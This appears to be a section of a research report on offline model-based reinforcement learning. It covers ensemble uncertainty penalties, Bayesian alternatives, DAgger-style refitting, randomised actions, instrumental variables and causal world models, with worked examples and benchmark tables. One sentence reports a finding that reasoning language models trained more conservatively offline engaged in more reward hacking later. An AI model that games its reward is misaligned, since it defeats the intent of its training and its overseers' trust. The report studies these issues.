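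Sims and colleagues infer that uncertainty penalties work on D4RL mostly by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain in the same faraway states. That seems right for Hopper and Walker2d, but less so for HalfCheetah, where performance hardly dropped under the true dynamics. This doesn't mean model error is harmless in general. They note that the models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that with worse models the two problems could occur together.

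### When every network is wrong in the same way

Most penalties rely on an ensemble of networks that should disagree where data are scarce. *UNIQ* (2026) cites evidence that the approach works reasonably well under distribution shift, though the size of the disagreement depends on the task.

But networks trained on the same log can agree because they have all learned the same error. Every network fitted to the helmsman's records would predict that the rudder has no effect, and more data would make their predictions more similar. Penalizing disagreement therefore does not correct for endogeneity.

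Ensemble disagreement can also fall during a rollout while the error persists. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model used in earlier versions of Dreamer. When rollouts began in unfamiliar states, the model tended to pull them towards familiar regions of its latent space, even if the real robot would have ended up elsewhere. The ensemble then agreed again because the imagined states looked familiar. If those regions also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. The evidence for the pull is partly visual, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a firm result.

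Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, compared disagreement among three networks with physical error on the block-pushing task Push-T. The networks predicted compressed image features, and a separate readout converted these into positions. For a single step on familiar data, disagreement was a fair guide to error, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout. The test closest to a change of policy used actions unlike those in the data. By the tenth step of that test, error was 2.6 times its usual size, while disagreement was only 1.2 times its usual size.

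Changing the physics gave a worse result. On a slippery floor, the one-step error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change of lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. Khan and Šiljak traced this to the networks not using the block's motion between frames, where a slippery floor would show up. A more varied ensemble wouldn't help if all its members ignored the motion. Khan and Šiljak trained their networks for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, but that model ignored the motion too. They don't claim that MOPO or MOReL fails, since both work with positions and velocities instead of images.

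Human judgement is one source of outside information. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) ask people to compare imagined rollouts and then use their preferences to correct the model, arguing that people easily spot impossible physics. But RENEW uses the model's uncertainty to decide where to concentrate the corrections, so it may still miss errors that the whole ensemble shares.

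### The case against pessimism

If an agent is too cautious, it goes back to the policy that produced the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. Machine A pays out half the time, and nobody in the log played machine B. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent always plays A.

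A Bayesian agent treats B's payout rate as unknown, plans for the average over the possibilities, and can revise its plan as it sees results. Suppose it has 100 plays and spends ten of them on B, which is enough to tell whether B is better. If B pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times instead of 50. If B pays out 10% of the time, it wins about 46 times. The agent therefore risks losing about 4 wins for a chance to gain about 40, provided that a bad play only means a missed payout and not a crash.

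Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this to robots. It trains 100 networks as a rough sample of the possible worlds, picks one for each imagined rollout, and trains a policy with a memory so that it can adapt to whichever world it is in. NEUBAY doesn't penalize uncertainty. It lets rollouts run long, stopping when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log, often after 64 to 512 steps.

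NEUBAY uses long rollouts to reduce overestimation. As in TD-MPC, the predicted return is the sum of the imagined rewards plus a learned value V for everything after the last step. With γ = 0.99, V has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. If V is the main source of overestimation, as Sims and colleagues argue, longer rollouts should reduce it. Consistent with this, ending rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log instead of the maximum, cut NEUBAY's average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5, mostly because value estimates were far too high.

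NEUBAY is still cautious in that it stops where the networks disagree, so it depends on the same imperfect signal. Adding a small penalty made little difference on average, and a large one lowered the D4RL score to 57.4. On Hopper's medium data, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues find that NEUBAY does best on poor data or data with moderate coverage, and is weaker when the dataset is narrow. On a set of maze tasks it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also plans over a range of possible models but keeps a penalty, because in some regions none of the networks may generalise well.

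Other researchers make long-range predictions without chaining single-step ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) presents a model that directly predicts the distribution of states any number of steps ahead, so it never has to use its own output as input.

### Where the methods stand

This table averages the D4RL scores that Ni and colleagues and Sims and colleagues report for the same three robots. It uses revised datasets, so the scores differ from the 2020 scores. VIPO penalises inconsistency in the value function and was the strongest method in Ni and colleagues' comparison.

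| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 2.4 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 62.7 | 36.5 |
| MOPO (2020) | 25.9 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| RAMBO (2022) | 24.4 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| MOBILE (2023) | 29.7 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| RAVL (2024) | 27.6 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 109.2 | 77.3 |
| VIPO (2025) | 32.0 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 113.6 | 83.6 |
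| NEUBAY (2025) | 31.9 | 79.7 | 94.0 | 115.0 | 80.1 |

Pessimistic and Bayesian methods now score about the same on these tasks, and the type of data matters more than the choice between them. The scores are probably higher than someone with only a log would get, because Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. They say this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. The ramp example shows how much can depend on one such setting, λ.

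Penalties like MOPO's remain the usual approach, according to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), which also says that poor uncertainty estimates often make the policy worse. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested several values of λ on a simulated four-legged robot. A higher λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated rewards but also lowered the imagined reward. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies, from cautious to optimistic, instead of fixing one value, and chooses among them once the agent can act.

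Staying close to a known policy can also work well without an uncertainty penalty. Han and Yilmaz (2026), in *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model*, trained a simulated robot arm to imitate 50 demonstrations of each of eight tasks, then improved the policy entirely inside a fixed world model. A term in the loss kept the new policy near the imitated one. Average success reached 92.8%, up from 62% or 71% for imitation alone (the paper gives both figures). The same procedure reached 79.8% with a world model that hadn't also learned to infer actions from pairs of images.

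*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in language models trained to reason, more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking when the models later learned online.

### Familiar actions and modest policies

Keeping the plan near the data resembles the economists' advice to trust an old model only for modest changes of policy. MOPO's guarantee involves the same trade-off, since policies further from the data may be better, but there is less reason to trust the model's predictions about them. However, Leeper and Zha test whether people would suspect that the policy rule had changed, while MOPO's penalty depends on the model's uncertainty about each state and action.

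In the example of the two rival shops, the models in an ensemble trained on the owner's random discounts would make similar predictions about what a discount earns. The penalty would therefore be close to zero, even though the data include no period of daily discounting, and the planner would still discount every day and provoke the rival. A penalty like BRAC-v's, on the distance between the new policy and the old one, would offer more protection, because a rival has little reason to react to a shop that discounts slightly more often than before.

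A robot working alone doesn't need to stay close to the policy that produced its log if the log covers all the actions well and is missing nothing important. It can combine the logged actions into a completely different policy.

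## Refitting, experiments and built-in structure

Staying near the data limits the harm a wrong model can do, but the model stays wrong. Designers can try to correct it by refitting it on the planning policy's own data, by randomising some of the actions, or by building in knowledge that the data can't supply. These repairs reach different failures:

| Failure | Refit on the planning policy's data | Randomise actions | Build in structure |
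| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model absorbs the old policy | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the structure is right |
| The plan leaves the data | Yes, where the new policy goes | Only near the states where the random actions happen | Yes, if the same laws hold there |
| The planner selects the model's errors | Yes, but new errors can appear each round | Partly | Partly |
| Other agents respond | Only if their response settles down | No | Only with a good model of how they respond |

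### Refitting on the planner's own data

Control engineers have long tested a controller on the real machine, recorded what went wrong, refitted the model and tried again. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm, called DAgger, with a guarantee:

1. Plan with the current model.
2. Collect new transitions, half by running the planned policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations.
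3. Add them to all the earlier data, refit the model and return to step 1.

Their analysis also shows what is wrong with a single batch of old data. Let C_new be the largest density ratio between the planned policy and the batch, and C_best the same ratio for whichever policy we would like to match. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a planner that solves its problem exactly, the planned policy falls short of the other one by at most

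γH² × (C_new + C_best) × δ_old

where δ_old is the average share of probability that the model misplaces on the batch. C_best is unavoidable, since nobody can hope to match a policy that goes where there are no data. C_new is the real trouble, because nobody knows the planned policy until after the model is fitted. For the warehouse robot and its ramp, C_new was 500.

DAgger removes C_new. Half of each round's data comes from the planned policy itself, so a model that is wrong where that policy goes can no longer have a low training error. The bound becomes

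2γH² × C_best × δ_mix

where δ_mix is the average error on the mixed data over all the rounds. The first 1,000 transitions that DAgger collects include about 250 from the ramp, where the old policy's batch had about one.

The guarantee covers the best policy found in any round, not necessarily the last one. That policy may still be poor if no model of the chosen type can fit the mixed data. But the engineer will see a high training error in that case, whereas a model fitted to one old batch can have a low training error and still produce a terrible policy.

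This matters most when every available model is somewhat wrong. Older control theory required inputs varied enough to reveal the whole system, and assumed that the true system was among the candidate models. If it isn't, even varied data can't make the fitted model match the true system. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve is accurate only near the points used to fit it, so those points should be where the controller will operate.

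Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a state described by 21 numbers and four controls. One task was to hover in strong random gusts. In one version, the controls also acted a step late, a delay the linear models couldn't represent. In each version, fitting a model to a single source of data worked well for only one of three sources. DAgger worked with all three, and eventually outperformed the expert controller that had supplied some of the data.

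An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used the expert only in the first round and collected all later data from its own policies. It improved at first and then plateaued. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the expert's records becoming such a tiny fraction of the data that they have little effect on the fit. DAgger therefore keeps an even split between expert data and data from its own policies.

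### Learning from a fall, and failing to learn

Refitting can correct the balancing robot's model because the planner's mistake produces the missing data, but the robot may fall over in the process. The old log fixed only the combination a − 0.7b = 0.5. Suppose the fitted model is (a, b) = (0.5, 0), so the planner switches the motor off. The lean then grows by 20% a step, and the new records give a = 1.2. Together with the old equation, this gives b = 1.

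Refitting can fail to correct a different wrong model. Suppose the objective penalises the squared lean and the squared motor push equally. The model with a = 0.99 and b = 0.70 also fits the old log, and the best policy under that model is almost exactly the old controller, u = −0.7x. The new data therefore look like the old data, and refitting leaves the model unchanged. This is nearly harmless here, since the old controller's penalty is only about 2% higher than the best controller's.

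In the boat example, it is harmful. Suppose the boat has to move sideways into a channel, and the planner's model, fitted to the helmsman's records, assigns the rudder no effect. If the planner's objective includes any penalty for turning the rudder, the planner never turns it. Every new record then has a rudder angle of zero, so the fitted slope stays at zero however many times the model is refitted, and the boat never reaches the channel.

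When other people respond to the policy, each refit also changes what the next model has to predict, and the process may not converge.

### Grasps that miss the cube

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), refitting corrected an exploited error. Sommer and Schilling trained a neural network to improve plans using the outcomes predicted by a frozen world model. Planning this way takes nine model rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method.

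In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a target. Sommer and Schilling found that in the failures with LeWorldModel, the arm would close its gripper beside the cube, but the model would predict that the cube had attached to the arm. A more thorough search can't help, because the model predicts that the bad grasp works.

They ran the trained planners in the simulator for 3,600 episodes, mixed the results equally with the original expert data, fine-tuned the world model on the mixture and retrained the planner. These are the results for targets 25 steps away:

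| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The adjusted score, labeled "hard" in the paper, covers the same tests as the plain success rate. An arm that doesn't move passes 56% of them, and the adjusted score is the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner gains.

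LeWorldModel's improvement of 2.3 points amounts to three or four of the 150 test episodes, though false grasps became much rarer. A second round of refitting didn't improve it further, with success on the validation tasks at 93.00% after the first round and 92.75% after the second. For PLDM, the second round raised validation success from 83.25% to 90.33%. Sommer and Schilling say that refitting reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that they can't yet predict when exploitation will return.

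Missing a cube in a simulator does no harm, but with a car or a patient, learning that a plan was bad by the same procedure would mean carrying out a plan that exploits the model's errors.

### Looking for errors before a plan uses them

If a simulator is available, the software can search for the model's errors directly instead of waiting for a planner to encounter them. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Minecraft with an eight-billion-parameter video model. In each of 32 simulated worlds, the software tries eight random action sequences from the same state and measures how badly the model predicts each result.

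Always training on the worst prediction made training unstable. Some scenes are visually complicated, and a large error there may have little to do with the action. Miao and colleagues therefore split each error into the scene's average error and a remainder attributed to the action. They then pair difficult scenes with easier actions and simple scenes with harder ones.

They also use the shared starting state to teach the model what an action changes. Training pulls the prediction towards the true outcome and pushes it away from the most similar-looking outcome of a different action. Gaggar and colleagues used the same kind of comparison as a test rather than for training.

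| Training data | Movement matched the command | Error in camera rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model's | 24.0% | 0.691 |
| Random simulator data | 35.6% | 0.639 |
| Data chosen by the model's errors | 39.3% | 0.503 |
| The same, plus contrasting outcomes | 42.5% | 0.407 |

Well over half of the gain in matching commands came from random simulator data. Some of that gain probably arose because the original model couldn't produce Minecraft-style video at all. The targeted methods did more for camera rotation. Miao and colleagues measured how well the video follows commands and didn't test plans made with the model.

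Where there is no simulator and real trials are dangerous, people might be able to supply the corrections. RENEW, the method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues that learns from comparisons of imagined rollouts, asks which of two is more realistic. For each rollout, let ℓ be the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to its steps. The predicted chance that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B is

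1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_B − ℓ_A))

Suppose an imagined agent reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by walking through a wall, or in seven by walking round it. If ℓ is −1 for the first rollout and −3 for the second, the model predicts only a 12% chance that a person will find the second more realistic. If the person chooses the second, training makes walking through walls less probable. People have to be asked which rollout is more realistic, because if they were asked which does the task better, they might well choose the shortcut through the wall.

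Each comparison carries little information, so training a model from scratch with this method took about a million labels to match ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model takes far fewer labels. With 1,600, accuracy on ten-by-ten mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when the comparisons concentrated on uncertain predictions, and to 93.2% when they didn't.

In these experiments, however, a program that knew the true dynamics supplied the labels, so the results don't show how well people would label. Some errors also aren't visible, such as when the boat's rudder does nothing in a rollout that looks like an ordinary windy day.

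### Adding noise on purpose

Randomising the actions deals directly with a model that has absorbed the old policy. Suppose the balancing robot's software adds a small random push v to the old controller and records it, so that u = −0.7x + v. Substituting this into the true system gives

x′ = 1.2x + u + noise = 0.5x + v + noise

The random push has nothing to do with the lean or with the knocks that make up the noise, so the slope from regressing x′ on v is the motor's true effect:

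Cov(x′, v) / Var(v) = b = 1

The old equation, a − 0.7b = 0.5, then gives a = 1.2.

The extra pushes also make the robot wobble. Pushes with a tenth of the standard deviation of the system's own noise raise the variance of the lean by 1%. Pushes ten times as large double the variance but give the same precision in a hundredth of the steps. The total extra variance over the run is the same in both cases. The longer experiment with smaller pushes is better for a robot that falls over once it leans past a certain angle.

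Pooling old data with new can bias the estimate of an action's effect. Suppose the boat's planner sets the rudder at random, with a variance of 1, and collects as many records as the helmsman did. The new records alone give the true slope of 1. The helmsman's rudder angles have a variance of 2 and the old records give a slope of 0, so a regression on the pooled records gives 1/(1 + 2), or a third. DAgger's rule of keeping all the data suits a model whose training data lacks coverage, but when the old records are confounded, it is better to estimate the action's effect from the randomised records alone.

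Adding noise to actions also explores only states near those the policy already visits. A warehouse robot that jitters its wheels in the corridor can learn a lot about how it moves there without learning anything about how it moves on the ramp.

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) replaced experts' actions with random ones at varying probabilities, in tasks where two to four agents have to coordinate, for instance by giving way to each other. The more often they did so, the better the learned model predicted the results of policies unlike the experts'. For adversarial policies, prediction error fell by up to two orders of magnitude.

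### When nobody can randomise

Sometimes the log already contains a source of near-random variation. Suppose two helmsmen share the boat, and one of them, whatever the wind, holds the rudder half a unit further to starboard than the other. The rota is alphabetical. On that helmsman's shifts the average rudder angle is 0.5 higher and the average drift is also 0.5 higher, so the rudder's effect is

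difference in average drift / difference in average rudder angle = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

This is correct, although nobody recorded the wind. The rota is an instrumental variable, or instrument, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. It changes the action.
2. It is unrelated to the unrecorded causes of the outcome.
3. It affects the outcome only through the action.

The data can confirm the first condition. The other two usually have to be defended by argument, and small violations change the estimate a lot. If the wind averages 0.1 higher on the first helmsman's shifts, the rudder difference shrinks to 0.4, the drift difference grows to 0.6, and the estimate becomes 1.5. If the wind is the same on average but that helmsman also trims the sails in a way that reduces the drift by 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.6.

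This problem is much worse when the instrument is weak, meaning that it barely changes the action. If the difference in habit is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same imbalance in the wind gives an estimate of −3. Even with a valid instrument that weak, estimating the effect to within 0.1 would take about 640,000 records, compared with 6,400 for the stronger one.

In reinforcement learning, Luofeng Liao and colleagues showed in 2021 how to recover a transition function from confounded records using an instrument, and plan with it. Their result requires the hidden disturbance to add to the effect of the state and action, as the wind does here. For a medical treatment, a doctor's preference for one drug or the distance to a hospital might serve as an instrument, but an instrument for a robot's joints is much harder to think of. A linear model also needs at least as many separate instruments as there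 are numbers in the action, which would be 38 for the simulated dog.

The deliberate push v is also an instrument. Engineers know that it meets the second condition because they generated it themselves.

### Switching the controls off

Another kind of experiment is to occasionally take no action. If the balancing robot's motor switches off at random on one step in ten, those steps show directly that the lean grows by 20% without the motor. On the other steps it halves, and the difference is the motor's effect.

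*IADD-TR* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into the model. Its network first predicts what the action does to the current state, then what the environment does from there on its own. This split is arbitrary without a constraint, because the network could put part of the natural motion in the first stage and undo it in the second. Liang and colleagues therefore require a zero action to leave the state unchanged in the first stage, and replace 10% of the agent's real actions with zero.

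They checked the split in a small simulated system in which an action changes an object's velocity and a damped spring then moves it. The old policy chose its actions largely from the object's position and velocity. Each row uses the same total amount of training data:

| Share of zero actions | Error in the state just after the action | Correlation with the true effect of the action | Error in the next state |
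| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.04 | 0.35 | 0.00023 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00022 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.00023 |
| 30% | 0.037 | 0.89 | 0.00024 |
| 40% | 0.011 | 0.97 | 0.00024 |

Adding zero actions barely changes the model's error in the next state, but its estimate of the action's effect goes from mostly wrong to nearly right. Part of that improvement only reflects how the model divides its prediction between stages. Without zero actions, nothing ties the first stage to a physical quantity, so a poor score there doesn't prove that the whole model would mispredict an unfamiliar action. The table also comes from a single training run.

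The full method also corrects value estimates for actions that the old policy rarely took. On five simulated robots, it generally learned faster than MBPO or reached higher returns. The advantage was smallest on the hopping robot.

The method only makes sense if a zero action means leaving the system alone. A shopkeeper can do this by ordering nothing. But a drone with zero thrust falls, so its designer would have to find another neutral action.

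### Building in what is already known

Knowledge from outside the data can replace an experiment. If the maker of the balancing robot's motor states that b = 1, the old log is enough to show that a = 1.2. Physical laws and other known rules can constrain larger models in the same way. A model that conserves momentum, or one in which stock falls by exactly what customers buy, has fewer ways to fit the log but predict wrongly outside it.

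But the engineer can't tell from the log that the added knowledge is wrong. Suppose the engineer looks up the wrong motor and sets b at 0.3. Then a = 0.71 still fits the log perfectly. To cancel a lean in one step, the planner pushes with u = −2.37x, which is far too hard with the real motor. The robot tips to the other side, leaning 17% further than before, and each correction makes the lean worse.

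When other people are involved, the most useful structure is a separation between how people act and what happens as a result. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a model given the state and everyone's actions can learn what happens next without data on anyone's intentions, provided those intentions affect the outcome only through the actions and the data vary enough. But to predict the result of a new policy, someone must also specify how the others will act.

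For the two rival shops, the split lets the owner keep using the record of how many customers came at each pair of prices. But if the owner uses the log of one-day discounts to predict how often the rival will match a permanent discount, the prediction will be wrong. It has to be based on something else, such as another town's price war or a theory of what rivals want. Xu's simulated economies base such predictions on theory.

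Causal graphs, which record the direct effects of variables on one another, are a more general form of structure. They could stop a model from predicting a reward at the door without taking the key into account. Ghosh and colleagues estimated such graphs from their data and used them to restrict which inputs each prediction could use. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs tended to predict better under new policies.

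The link between better graphs and better predictions disappeared among models trained with the same amount of random action. Random actions had improved both, and a model with no graph did just as well on the same data. The graph helped only when agents saw just part of the scene or the layout changed, and a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none. In these tasks, most of the improvement that might have been credited to causal structure came from random actions.

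A planner can also account for uncertainty about which structure applies. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents each possible change in the environment as an intervention on a causal model. The planner maintains a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the change that has occurred. For example, a warehouse robot could track both its position and the probability that the ramp is wet, which would rise after a slip. The paper proves that the value function remains piecewise linear and convex over a finite number of steps, a property that standard planning methods rely on. The robot still can't plan for changes that its designer left out of the model.

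### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned the causal relations that matter for its goal. In this sense, training on varied data cannot make a causal model unnecessary, even though many successful agents have no explicit one.

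The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Take an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying one is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 50%. Tell the agent that with probability q someone will make it rain, and otherwise the weather will take its course. Raise q until the agent starts carrying the umbrella. If that happens at q = 0.375, its decisions imply a natural chance of rain p that satisfies

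0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

so p is 0.2. Now tell the agent that someone has also stuck the barometer's needle at "storm". A robust agent still switches at 0.375, because the needle doesn't cause rain. If someone has seeded the clouds instead, it switches earlier. With enough questions of this kind, one can reconstruct the graph and all the probabilities in it, including those for variables that the agent never observes.

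The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" changes, which alter a variable without reference to the others, and it knows which change has occurred.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.
- The environment isn't one of the rare cases in which effects cancel exactly.

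If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the reconstructed model is approximately right, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

The assumption about the decision's effects rules out the shop, the balancing robot and almost every other problem where people plan with a world model. Richens and Everitt made it to simplify their proofs and expected that others could drop it. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions change their environment, and they apply it to sequential decisions with a partly hidden state (*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, 2025).

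Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent's network contains a readable graph. It also considers changes to the environment, while this report's planners mostly face a change in their own policy. An agent that faces only policy changes needs to know what its own actions do, but not, for example, how clouds form. Marschak's advice to economists, to learn as much structure as the decision requires, applies here too.

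The theorem also doesn't make causal knowledge any easier to get. The helmsman's log fits a boat whose rudder has an effect of 1 and a calmer boat whose rudder is broken equally well, so no training method can distinguish the two from the log alone.
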